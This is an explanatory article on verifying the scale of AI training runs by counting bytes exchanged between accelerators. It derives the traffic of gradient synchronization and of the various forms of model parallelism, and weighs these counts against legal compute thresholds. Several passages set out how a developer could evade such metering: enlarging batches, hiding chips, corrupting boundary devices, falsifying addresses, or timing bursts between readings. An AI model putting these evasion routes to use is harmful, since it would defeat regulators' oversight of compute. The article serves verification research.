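# Measuring the scale of AI training by the bytes that accelerators exchange

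## What a count of transmitted bytes is meant to show

Developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs), which send one another data throughout the training run. Measuring training by transmitted bytes means adding up that data and estimating the size of the run from the total. Regulators and treaty inspectors are the most likely users of such an estimate, because some rules already depend on how much computation went into a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that all three rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None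 has an independent technical way to check those figures, and a byte total is one possible check.

### How training produces traffic

A neural network consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training searches for good values for them. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software uses the errors in those predictions to compute a gradient, a second list with one number per parameter, which gives the direction and amount by which to adjust each parameter. Each such adjustment of the parameters is called a step, and a large run takes thousands or millions of steps. The global batch is the number of tokens that all the accelerators together process in one step.

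Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. For a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, a common approximation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the gradient takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With a global batch of 1 million tokens, the run takes 20,000 steps.

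A single accelerator would need far too long for a large run, so developers use data parallelism, in which several copies of the model each process a different share of every batch. Each copy computes a gradient from its own share. If each copy applied only its own gradient, the copies would differ after the first step, and the developer would end up with several models, each trained on a fraction of the data. The copies therefore combine their gradients at every step, usually by an all-reduce (an exchange after which every participant holds the sum), and all apply the same update, which keeps them identical.

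*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the simplest accounting for its estimates, in which each copy sends one full gradient per step and receives one full averaged gradient back. If each number takes two bytes, each copy of the 1-billion-parameter model above sends 2 GB per step, or 40 TB over the run.

The worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. For most of the training, one copy of the model occupied 128 NVIDIA H100 accelerators and took about 6.2 seconds per step. In each step, a copy read roughly 278 KB of text and had to share a gradient of about 810 GB, assuming two bytes per number. Almost all the data that passes between copies is thus gradient, which contains one number per parameter. A byte count can therefore provide information about the model even if nobody looks at the contents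 of the messages.

### Capacity, rate and volume

Writing about interconnect, the links between accelerators, often confuses three quantities that behave differently. Link capacity is the number of bytes per second that a link could carry, traffic rate is the number it actually carries, and traffic volume is the total number of bytes it carries over a run.

In an experiment from July 2026, described in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) connected two servers, with four accelerators in total, by an Ethernet link with a capacity of 100 Gbit/s, or 12.5 GB/s in each direction. While they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, traffic between the servers averaged about 2 GB/s and totaled more than 10 TB. When they trained the same model over the same link with a method that synchronizes the servers only every 500 steps, the total fell to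 about 100 GB. Capacity limits how much data a link can carry in a given time (this one could have moved 45 TB each way in an hour), but the actual volume can be anywhere below that limit.

Units can also cause confusion, because network equipment is usually rated in bits per second and accelerator links in bytes per second, which differ by a factor of eight. Some figures add the two directions together, so "600 GB/s bidirectional" means 300 GB/s each way on a symmetric link.

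Measuring volume has two advantages over measuring rate. First, a cumulative counter includes any burst between two readings. The monitor in the two-server experiment took a reading every 15 seconds, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that a cheat could escape a rate-based alarm by timing transmissions to fall between readings. They found the volume over an hour a much more reliable trigger. Second, training more slowly doesn't lower the volume if the steps and exchanges stay the same. An operator under a rate limit can still reach the same total compute by training for longer, although Sarbakysh and Moskvin think this a minor worry, since a sensible limit would slow training by something like a factor of 100. To lower the volume, the operator has to exchange gradients less often or make them smaller.

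### Four questions about a run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calls the party that makes a claim about its chip use the "prover" and the party that checks the claim the "verifier". A verifier might use a byte total to estimate the model's size, the number of accelerators involved, or the compute used, or simply to check whether the chips were training at all. The total is more useful for some of these purposes than for others.

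A verifier who can tell how many training steps the total covers can work out the model's size fairly directly. Dividing the bytes per step by the bytes per number gives the number of parameters, so 2 GB per step at two bytes per number means 1 billion parameters. If the prover in fact used four bytes per number, the model had only 500 million.

Counting accelerators is harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the count matters to a verifier because a prover can conceal part of its training by reporting on only some of its chips. But network cards and switches provide information only about the devices directly attached to them, and the number of bytes each copy of the model sends hardly changes as more copies join. The verifier would have to add up meter readings across the whole cluster, and the total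 would omit any chip without a meter.

The legal thresholds refer to compute, which a verifier cannot calculate from the byte total without knowing the global batch size. The byte total gives parameters × steps, whereas compute depends on parameters × tokens, and the number of tokens is the number of steps times the global batch size. Suppose the developer of the 1-billion-parameter model doubles the batch to 2 million tokens. The run now takes 10,000 steps and each copy sends 20 TB instead of 40 TB, for the same 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A verifier who does not know the batch size could misestimate the compute by a factor of two, and by more if the batch differs more.

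The count can be least precise when it is used only to tell whether the chips were training at all. Accelerators also run finished models for users, which is called inference, and separate copies of a finished model have no gradients to share. Shavit noted in 2023 that inference needs far less bandwidth between chips than training, and most of the later work on interconnect builds on this difference.

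Counting arithmetic operations would measure compute more directly than counting bytes. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme in which the chip meters its clock cycles or some other sign of activity and signs the readings with a private key. Citing earlier work at RAND, Ansari reports that H100 accelerators already have counters for operations and for traffic on NVLink (NVIDIA's fast link between accelerators) and PCIe (the general-purpose link to the host computer). The advantage of bytes is that they leave the chip, so the devices at both ends of a cable, or a switch in between, can count them and the verifier can compare the counts. That advantage disappears if the verifier relies on the chip's own counters alone. Ansari rates these counters as the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging.

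### From export thresholds to verification

US export policy first regulated interconnect as a property of the individual chip. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule dated October 7, which created an export category called 3A090 for high-performance chips and required a license to send them to China. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest of the rule, gives the interconnect threshold. The category covered only chips that had, or could be programmed to have, an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more over all inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory. A lower tier, with lighter controls, began at 150 GB/s or at a processing speed of 8 trillion operations per second, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*. Although stated as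 a transfer rate, the threshold applied to a chip's capacity, regardless of how its owner used it. A manufacturer could therefore keep a fast chip out of 3A090 by giving it slower links.

A year later the bureau dropped the interconnect test from 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with two measures of the chip itself. Total processing performance scores arithmetic speed, taking account of the width of the numbers, and performance density relates that score to the chip's area. The change took effect on November 17, 2023. The bureau said it adopted the new parameters because some chips below the 2022 thresholds were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

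Capacity remained a regulatory criterion a little longer in Executive Order 14110, also of October 2023. As Ansari recounts, the order imposed reporting duties on cloud providers with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking, until a new order revoked it in January 2025.

Meanwhile, researchers had begun to ask how a verifier could check training after the chips were sold. Shavit's 2023 scheme is the natural comparison for a byte total because it would establish total training compute, among other things, but its evidence comes from the model's weights (its parameters). Firmware on each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in memory. The prover would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips and check, partly by retraining, that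 the transcripts account for the logged weights, while supply-chain monitoring would make sure that no large stock of chips had gone missing. Shavit uses interconnect bandwidth only to decide which chips need attention, since it is higher in specialized accelerators than in consumer graphics cards.

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed using interconnect itself as a tool of verification, in a scheme called "fixed set". As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the builder assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each chip in advance to connect only to the others in that pod. Links inside the pod are fast, but connections out of it are so slow that joining many pods for one large run becomes difficult. A hardware root of trust, a secure component on which the other checks depend, would protect the arrangement, and the chips would stop working if they detected altered firmware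 or additional chips. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser version, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with chips it has authenticated, up to a number that a regulator can raise or lower.

Repairs are a practical problem for both versions, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and operators must replace them. Data parallelism is a more serious problem. A prover could train one copy of the model in each supposedly separate pod and pass averaged gradients between pods through a handful of compromised devices. It would then have to defeat only those devices instead of every chip. Byte meters would share this weakness, because the traffic between pods would run through the devices whose counters the prover had corrupted.

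Scher and Thiergart use the idea to propose a limit on how fast data may enter and leave a pod, with an occasional high-speed window so that operators can load a model in reasonable time. They handle the amount of compute separately. The prover keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier checks that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Verification reports from 2025 also treat traffic as evidence of how chips are being used. O'Gara and colleagues list communication patterns, the number of accelerators and steady high utilization among the signs that software might use to recognize frontier-scale training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips so that a verifier can look for discrepancies with declared uses. They propose measuring the quantity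 of compute with other instruments, such as power meters, whose readings give an expected total to compare with the declared workloads. In Ansari's April 2026 list of 20 hardware mechanisms, the metering proposals likewise count operations rather than traffic, while the networking proposals restrict bandwidth.

These proposals limit what links can carry, classify the pattern of traffic, or examine its contents. None uses cumulative bytes to measure the size of a training run. The closest is Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor, which keeps a running total of the bytes sent between servers. It raises an alarm when more than 2 GB pass within an hour, which is enough to flag probable training but doesn't measure the run's size.

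## Predicting the bytes from gradient synchronization

The byte counter on an accelerator should advance by a predictable amount at every training step, because the gradient always has the same size and the software exchanges it the same way. The amount is easiest to predict for ordinary data parallelism, in which every accelerator holds a complete copy of the model. Let S be the size of the gradient in bytes and n the number of accelerators that exchange it.

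The most obvious method would be for each of n accelerators to send its whole gradient, of S bytes, to every other one. In *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic of training, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that each accelerator then sends (n − 1) × S bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters and two-byte gradients has S = 16 GB, so on 1,024 accelerators each one would send more than 16 TB per step. Training software normally uses methods that send fewer bytes, usually the ring all-reduce for large gradients.

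### A ring of four accelerators

A ring all-reduce arranges the accelerators in a circle, and each one sends data only to the next. For example, four accelerators, A to D, each divide their gradient into quarters numbered 1 to 4. In each round, every accelerator sends one quarter to the next accelerator and receives a different quarter from the previous one.

In round 1, A sends its quarter 1 to B, which adds the numbers to its own quarter 1. B passes the sum to C in round 2, and C adds its own numbers and passes the result to D in round 3. D adds its own numbers and then holds quarter 1 summed over all four accelerators. The other quarters travel the same way but start at different accelerators, so after three rounds A holds the finished quarter 2, B holds quarter 3 and C holds quarter 4. These three rounds are the reduce-scatter, which leaves each accelerator with one quarter of the sum.

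Three more rounds, called the all-gather, distribute the finished parts. D sends quarter 1 to A, A forwards it to B, and B forwards it to C. The other quarters follow the same pattern. The table lists every transfer and shows which accelerators' numbers are already in the sum.

| Round | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to D | D sends to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quarter 1 (A) | quarter 2 (B) | quarter 3 (C) | quarter 4 (D) |
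| 2 | quarter 4 (D, A) | quarter 1 (A, B) | quarter 2 (B, C) | quarter 3 (C, D) |
| 3 | quarter 3 (C, D, A) | quarter 4 (D, A, B) | quarter 1 (A, B, C) | quarter 2 (B, C, D) |
| 4 | quarter 2 (all) | quarter 3 (all) | quarter 4 (all) | quarter 1 (all) |
| 5 | quarter 1 (all) | quarter 2 (all) | quarter 3 (all) | quarter 4 (all) |
| 6 | quarter 4 (all) | quarter 1 (all) | quarter 2 (all) | quarter 3 (all) |

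Each accelerator sends six quarters, or 1.5 × S, which is 24 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. It also receives 24 GB, so a counter that adds both directions would show 48 GB.

With n accelerators, the software divides the gradient into n pieces of S/n bytes. The reduce-scatter takes n − 1 rounds and the all-gather another n − 1, so each accelerator sends

2 × (n − 1) / n × S bytes per step.

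The formula matches the software that most clusters of NVIDIA accelerators use for these exchanges, the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library (NCCL). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, went through the library's code and found that its ring all-reduce has 2n − 1 steps, the last of which only receives. That leaves 2n − 2 sends. NVIDIA's benchmark for the library applies the same factor of 2(n − 1)/n when it converts the speed of an all-reduce into the speed of the links, according to code quoted in the forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*

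A prover cannot push every counter below this value just by changing the pattern of exchange. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) restates a theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan that in any all-reduce among n processes, at least one process must send at least 2(n − 1)/n × S. The theorem assumes that the processes add the gradients themselves, so it does not cover switches that add them. A prover can also still shift bytes from one chip to another. If one device collects all the gradients and returns the result, every other device sends only S, but the collector sends (n − 1) × S.

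Scher and Thiergart's simple count of one gradient sent and one received fits the ordinary participants in such an arrangement. In a large ring, each accelerator sends almost twice as much, or nearly 4 GB per step and 80 TB over the run for the 1-billion-parameter model.

### Why the volume reveals the model but not the cluster

The fraction (n − 1)/n approaches 1 as the group grows, so the volume per accelerator levels off at 2S. For the 8-billion-parameter model it does so quickly:

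| Accelerators (n) | Sent by each per step | Sent by all per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| 4 | 24 GB | 96 GB |
| 8 | 28 GB | 224 GB |
| 64 | 31.5 GB | 2.0 TB |
| 1,024 | 31.97 GB | 32.7 TB |

Increasing the cluster from 64 accelerators to 1,024 adds only 1.5 percent to what each accelerator sends. A verifier who knows only that the group is large can therefore estimate S, and from it the model size, by halving the bytes each accelerator sends per step. For any group of 64 or more, this estimate is too low by less than 2 percent. For a group of eight, it is 14 GB when S is 16 GB.

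Inferring the number of accelerators from the same reading is practically impossible. If the verifier knows S exactly and reads 31.5 GB, with a possible error of 1 percent in either direction, the group could have anywhere from about 40 to about 170 accelerators.

Actual readings are likely to be further off than that, because links carry more than the gradient. Avesani and colleagues put the overhead of network protocols at a few percent for large transfers between servers under good conditions, and at roughly 5 to 10 percent on PCIe. NCCL can also add bytes. Its protocol for large messages sends data without flags, but Hu and colleagues describe another, LL128, that adds an 8-byte flag to every 120 bytes of data, an increase of almost 7 percent. A third protocol, LL, which NCCL normally reserves for small messages, sends 4 bytes of flag with every 4 bytes of data, which doubles the count.

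### Trees and two-level exchanges

NCCL can also arrange the accelerators in a tree. Each one receives sums from those below it, adds its own numbers and passes the result upward. Once the root has the total, it sends it back down the tree. A tree has n − 1 connections, and each carries S bytes upward and S bytes downward. As Avesani and colleagues point out, the cluster therefore sends 2(n − 1) × S bytes in total, the same as in a ring, so the average per accelerator is also the same.

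However, the number of bytes sent can differ a good deal between individual accelerators in a tree. One at the bottom sends its gradient up once, a total of S, whereas one with a parent and two children sends S to each of them, a total of 3S. A verifier who measured only the accelerator at the bottom and assumed a ring would conclude that the model was half its real size.

NCCL evens this out by building two trees, each of which handles half of the gradient. NVIDIA's *Massively Scale Your Deep Learning Training with NCCL 2.4* explains that accelerators with children in one tree have none in the other. A typical accelerator then sends half the gradient to each of its two parents and each of its two children, for a total of 2S again.

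The trees branch only between servers, though. Hu and colleagues found that inside a server, NCCL links the accelerators in a chain, so the two at the ends have only one neighbor each. Issa, Sasongko and colleagues (2024) recorded the effect in *Snoopie*, using a profiler that tracks transfers between accelerators. When they ran NVIDIA's all-reduce test on eight accelerators in one server, all eight exchanged almost the same amount of data with the ring, but the first and last exchanged less than the other six with the tree. Issa and colleagues expected this difference because the ends of a chain should move half as much data as the middle.

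How often this matters depends on the size of the messages. A ring of 1,024 accelerators needs 2,046 rounds and a balanced tree only about 20, so trees are much faster when the delay of each round outweighs the time to move the data. Hu and colleagues compared the two on 16 servers of the Alps supercomputer and found trees faster for small messages and rings faster for large ones. NVIDIA says NCCL automatically switches back to rings where they give more bandwidth. A gradient of many gigabytes will therefore often travel by ring, but a verifier doesn't have to rely on this if it averages over all the accelerators in a server.

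Some software splits the exchange into two levels to reduce delay. NVIDIA describes a version that performs a reduce-scatter inside each server, then several all-reduces between servers, and finally an all-gather inside each server. For the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,024 accelerators in servers of eight, each accelerator sends 28 GB inside its server and 3.97 GB to other servers. The total is 31.97 GB, the same as in a single large ring. A meter on one accelerator's network connection would record only about an eighth of that total, but the server's eight accelerators together send almost 32 GB to other servers. About 32 GB also leaves each server in a single ring that visits the servers one after another. With either method, S is therefore about half of the gradient traffic leaving a server.

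### Sharded data parallelism

Ordinary data parallelism wastes memory because every accelerator stores the same parameters, gradients and optimizer state (running statistics that the update rule keeps for each parameter). Sharded data parallelism divides some or all of this data among the accelerators. The best-known version is the Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO), which has three stages. Stage 1 divides the optimizer state, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 also divides the parameters. The full-sharding mode of Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) corresponds to stage 3.

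*ZeRO* (2019), which introduced the method, calculates how many bytes each arrangement needs. In stage 2, an accelerator updates only its own part of the model, so it needs only its own part of the summed gradient. A reduce-scatter delivers that part using about S bytes. After the update, an all-gather shares the new parameters using another S. The total of 2S is the same as for an ordinary all-reduce, which also consists of a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, but whose all-gather carries gradients instead of parameters. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) gives the same volume for stage 1.

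Stage 3 requires more communication because no accelerator keeps the whole model. *ZeRO++* (2023) lists three exchanges: the software gathers the parameters for the forward pass and then discards them, gathers them again to compute the gradients, and performs a reduce-scatter on the gradients. Each exchange sends about S.

| Method | What the accelerators divide among themselves | Exchanges per step | Volume | 8-billion-parameter model, large group |
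|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | nothing | all-reduce of gradients | 2S | 32 GB |
| ZeRO stage 1 | optimizer state | reduce-scatter of gradients, all-gather of parameters | 2S | 32 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | optimizer state, gradients | same as stage 1 | 2S | 32 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3, FSDP | optimizer state, gradients, parameters | two all-gathers of parameters, reduce-scatter of gradients | 3S | 48 GB |

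In a small group, each of these figures must be multiplied by (n − 1)/n. They hold only if parameters and gradients use the same number of bytes per value. If gradients take four bytes and parameters two, stage 3 sends 64 GB for this model instead of 48 GB.

A verifier who knows only the volume cannot distinguish an 8-billion-parameter model in stage 3 from a 12-billion-parameter model in stage 1. The baseline run in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server experiment used stage 3. With two-byte values and a single ring through all four accelerators, each server would send 36 GB per step to the other. If the total of about 10 TB counts what one server sent, the run took about 280 steps. A verifier who assumed ordinary data parallelism would expect 24 GB per step and infer about 420 steps instead.

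Gradient accumulation can widen the gap further. When a batch does not fit in memory, the software processes it in several passes, adds up the gradients and updates the model once at the end. In ordinary data parallelism, this adds no traffic. Avesani and colleagues give an example with eight accelerators that each process two portions of the batch before a single all-reduce.

In stage 3, however, the software discards the parameters after each pass and must gather them again for the next. With k passes per step, the gathers send 2k × S instead of 2S. Four passes and one final reduce-scatter send 9S, or 144 GB per step for the 8-billion-parameter model. If each accelerator keeps only its own part of the gradient between passes, the software must also repeat the reduce-scatter in every pass, and the volume rises to 12S. Stage 2 may also repeat the reduce-scatter, but its volume grows less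 because it gathers the parameters only once per step.

Operators have reasons to avoid such volumes. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes stage 3 as inefficient on slow networks and with small batches. ZeRO++ keeps a second copy of the parameters in each server, divided among its accelerators, so the software can gather parameters without using the network. The accelerators still exchange these bytes, but over links inside the server, which a network meter does not measure. A verifier therefore has to know the stage, the number of passes and the location of the meter before dividing the measured bytes by 2S or 3S.

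### From bytes to training compute

Many large models do not fit on one accelerator even with some sharding, so developers split each copy over M accelerators. Each accelerator holds about 1/M of the parameters and exchanges the gradient for those parameters with the accelerators that hold the same part in other copies. The n in the ring formula is then the number of copies. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, each accelerator's part of the gradient was 6.3 GB, so with many copies each accelerator would send about 12.7 GB per step. The accelerators that share a copy also exchange intermediate results, and the verifier has to leave this traffic out of the count.

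Let B be the gradient bytes that one accelerator sends over the whole run, b the bytes per gradient value, and G the global batch in tokens. For a run with many copies and a volume of 2S per step,

B = 2 × b × parameters × steps / M.

With G × steps training tokens, the usual approximation for compute becomes

training compute = 6 × G × parameters × steps.

The first equation gives parameters × steps = B × M / (2 × b). Putting this into the second gives

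training compute = 3 × G × M × B / b.

Suppose a developer trains the 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, with one accelerator per copy, two-byte gradients and a global batch of 4 million tokens. The run takes 250,000 steps, and each accelerator sends 8 petabytes (8 × 10¹⁵ bytes). The relation gives 3 × 4,000,000 × 1 × 8 × 10¹⁵ / 2 = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, which matches 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

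The final relation doesn't include the number of parameters or the number of steps. Doubling the model's size and halving the number of steps, with the same batch size, leaves both the bytes sent and the compute unchanged. A verifier who only wants to know the compute therefore needs G, M and b, but not the model's size.

The global batch size causes the most difficulty, because extra tokens in a batch add arithmetic but no gradient bytes. An accelerator adds up the gradients of all the tokens it has processed and sends only the sum, which has one value per parameter whether it comes from a thousand tokens or a million. *ZeRO* notes that the volume of data-parallel traffic is inversely proportional to the batch size, and treats this as an efficiency gain.

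A legal threshold in FLOP does not translate into a single number of bytes, because the bytes depend heavily on the batch size. At the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, with two-byte gradients and 128 accelerators per copy of the model, each accelerator would send about 13 petabytes if the batch were 4 million tokens, 3.3 petabytes if it were 16 million, and 0.8 petabytes if it were 64 million. Very large batches can slow or spoil learning, which limits how far developers can enlarge them. But the ZeRO paper reports that for its largest models, even batches spread over 1,000 accelerators did not reach that point, so a prover may still be able to reduce the bytes greatly by enlarging the batch.

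Stage 3 narrows this gap when the developer enlarges the batch through accumulation. Each additional pass gathers the parameters again, so the bytes per update rise with the number of passes. The verifier would have to replace the factor of 2 in the first equation with the actual number of exchanges. For stage 3 without accumulation, the factor is 3 and training compute is 2 × G × M × B / b. The unadjusted relation would overstate this compute by 50%.

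An error in M changes the compute estimate by the same factor. An accelerator that holds 1/128 of the model sends 1/128 of the gradient, so a verifier who assumed it held a complete copy would underestimate the compute by a factor of 128. A wrong assumption about the number of bytes per value also distorts the estimate. If the verifier assumes two bytes and the software uses four, the estimate is twice the true compute. Compressed gradients lead to an underestimate, which a prover who wants to appear small would prefer.

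The number of copies affects the estimate only when it is small. With two copies, each accelerator sends half the bytes the relation predicts, so the estimate is half the true compute. A single copy has nothing to synchronize, so B is zero no matter how long the training lasts.

### Looking for the missing cluster size

The relation does not contain the total number of accelerators, but a verifier may need that number to work out the global batch. Suppose that N accelerators take part and each copy processes t tokens per step. There are N/M copies, so G = t × N / M, and

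training compute = 3 × t × N × B / b.

The number of accelerators per copy cancels out, and N × B is the total number of bytes the accelerators send. If the verifier counts only half of the accelerators, the estimate of compute falls by half.

Adding up the counters across the whole cluster avoids the leveling-off, because the total grows with every accelerator added. In the 8-billion-parameter example, 512 accelerators send a total of 16.4 TB per step, and 1,024 send 32.7 TB. But a verifier can add up only the counters it knows about, and a verifier with a complete list of chips could count them instead.

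If a prover left 512 of the 1,024 accelerators off the list, the total would look like that of an honest run on 512. Each listed chip would show 31.97 GB per step instead of the expected 31.94 GB, a difference that would be easy to miss. The bytes sent and received would still balance, because the hidden part of the ring sends as many bytes as it receives. A verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the list is complete, which Shavit's supply-chain monitoring could provide.

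Counting the peers a chip communicates with usually reveals little about the number of accelerators, because the common synchronization methods need few peers. In a ring, an accelerator sends to one neighbor and receives from another, whether the ring has 8 members or 8,000. In NCCL's double trees, it has up to four neighbors. *Distributed and Stochastic Optimization Methods with Gradient Compression and Local Steps* (2021) describes butterfly all-reduce, for which the count would work. Each participant collects one piece of the gradient from everyone else and sends back the average, so it contacts all n − 1 peers. According to the same work, real systems typically use rings or trees, in which each participant contacts only a small subset of the others.

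Knowing which peers an accelerator has is more useful than knowing how many. If meters recorded the sender and receiver of each transfer, a verifier could follow a ring from neighbor to neighbor back to the start and count the accelerators to get n. The addresses would also reveal any undeclared accelerator, which a byte total cannot do. However, the meters would have to do more than count bytes, and a prover who controls the devices at the edge of the hidden group might be able to falsify the addresses.

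The prover could also declare the topology: how many accelerators there are, how they connect and how many share each model copy. The verifier could then check parts of the declaration against the byte counts. For example, an accelerator that supposedly holds 1/128 of a 405-billion-parameter model should not send 50 GB of gradient per step. The byte counts would be almost no help in checking the declared size of the cluster, for the same reason that they could not reveal it. To check that, the verifier would have to inspect the hardware and trace the cables. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's protocol relies on the prover to attest that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the readings.

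## Adding the traffic of models split over several accelerators

When one copy of a model is split over several accelerators, they exchange intermediate results, called activations, in addition to the gradient traffic between copies. A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer takes in a list of h numbers and outputs a new list of the same length, where h is the model's hidden width. In Llama 3.1 405B, h is 16,384, so at two bytes per number, the activations leaving a layer are 32.8 KB per token.

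Each token has its own activations, unlike the gradient, so activation traffic grows with the number of tokens instead of the number of steps. The amount that crosses a link depends on how the developer divides the model, and large runs usually combine several methods of division.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides every layer among t accelerators. *Megatron-LM* (2019) presented a simple way to do this and used it to train models of up to 8.3 billion parameters on 512 accelerators.

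A layer consists of an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. The feed-forward block multiplies the activations by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. With two accelerators, each one takes half the columns of the first matrix and computes half of the intermediate values. These values are complete, so each accelerator can apply the nonlinear function without communicating. It then multiplies them by the matching half of the rows of the second matrix. The resulting list has the full length h but includes only half of the contributions, so the two accelerators must add their lists with an all-reduce. The attention block is split in much the same way and also ends in an all-reduce.

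Each block needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and another in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. That makes four per layer. By the ring formula, each all-reduce sends 2(t − 1)/t × h numbers per token, so the total is 8h(t − 1)/t numbers, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) also calculates. At two bytes per number, each of the t accelerators sends

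16h × (t − 1)/t bytes per token per layer.

For Llama's width and t = 8, this is 229 KB, or seven times the size of the activations themselves.

Memory-saving techniques can raise the figure. Sequence parallelism divides some operations that ordinary tensor parallelism repeats on every accelerator. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) shows that it replaces the four all-reduces with four all-gathers and four reduce-scatters, which have the same total volume. However, each accelerator then stores only its own part of a block's input and must gather the rest again during the backward pass. Doing this for both blocks raises 16h to 20h. Some software also discards most activations and recovers them by repeating the whole forward pass, including its two all-reduces, which adds another 8h. The same paper proposes recomputing only the core of the attention block,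 which adds no traffic because the core lies between the exchanges.

Avesani and colleagues give the example of a small model, about the size of GPT-2, split by tensor parallelism over eight accelerators, which perform a 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass. Each accelerator would have to send nearly 60 GB/s, almost five times the capacity of the 100 Gbit/s link in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where NVLink can carry the traffic.

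### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator, or each tensor-parallel group, a different part of the layer stack, called a stage. Each stage sends its output to the next in the forward pass, and the next stage sends gradients back in the backward pass. Each transfer takes 2h bytes per token, so 4h bytes per token cross each boundary between stages in total. An accelerator in the middle of the pipeline also sends 4h bytes per token, half forward and half back.

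To keep all stages busy, the software splits the batch into microbatches and sends them through one after another. This changes the size and timing of the messages but not the total traffic. Interleaving increases the total because it gives each accelerator several separate groups of layers. For example, an accelerator that would have held layers 1 to 4 might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead. This shortens the idle time at the start and end of a batch, but the data now passes through the accelerator twice. With v groups per accelerator, the traffic is v times as large.

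Combining pipeline and tensor parallelism duplicates some traffic. After an all-reduce, all t accelerators in a stage hold the same output, and each would send a full copy to its counterpart in the next stage. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* describes how to avoid this by having each accelerator send only 1/t of the output over the network and the receiving group reassemble it over NVLink. A network meter would then record 4h/t bytes per token for each accelerator instead of 4h, but the NVLink meter would record part of the difference.

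Pipeline transfers are small and go to only one neighbor in each direction, so they can run between servers. "Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM" (2021) recommends tensor parallelism up to the number of accelerators in a server and pipeline parallelism beyond that.

### Context parallelism

Very long texts can exceed an accelerator's memory even when the model fits. Context parallelism divides each text among c accelerators. Most of a layer's work processes each token separately and needs no exchange, but attention uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, the keys and the values. The accelerators pass these lists around a ring or collect them with an all-gather.

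Suppose that the keys and the values each have k numbers per token. Gathering both sends 2k(c − 1)/c numbers, and a reduce-scatter of their gradients in the backward pass sends the same amount. At two bytes, each accelerator sends

8k × (c − 1)/c bytes per token per layer,

counting every token of the text and not only those in the accelerator's own part. Software that gathers the keys and values again for the backward pass sends half as much again. In the original design of attention k equals h, but many newer models use far shorter lists. Llama 3.1 405B has k = 1,024, and with 8-way tensor parallelism each accelerator handles only 128 of those numbers.

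In context parallelism, the c accelerators hold the same weights and process different tokens, so they must add up their gradients just as separate model copies do. The n in the ring formula for gradients therefore includes these accelerators.

### Expert parallelism and DeepSeek-V3

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in many layers with a set of smaller networks called experts. A router picks K of them for each token. Expert parallelism places the experts on different accelerators, so a token's activations must travel to the chosen experts and back. Since any accelerator may need to send to any other, this exchange is an all-to-all.

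If the router spreads the tokens evenly over p accelerators, a fraction 1/p of the choices falls on an expert that is already local. Avesani and colleagues therefore put the volume of one all-to-all at K(p − 1)/p times the accelerator's token data. An expert layer needs two in the forward pass, out and back, and two in the backward pass. With 2h bytes per token, the volume is

8Kh × (p − 1)/p bytes per token per expert layer.

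In expert parallelism, each accelerator in the group has its own tokens, whereas in tensor parallelism all t accelerators work on the same ones. If the router distributes tokens unevenly, accelerators with popular experts receive and return more data, so a verifier should average the traffic over the group.

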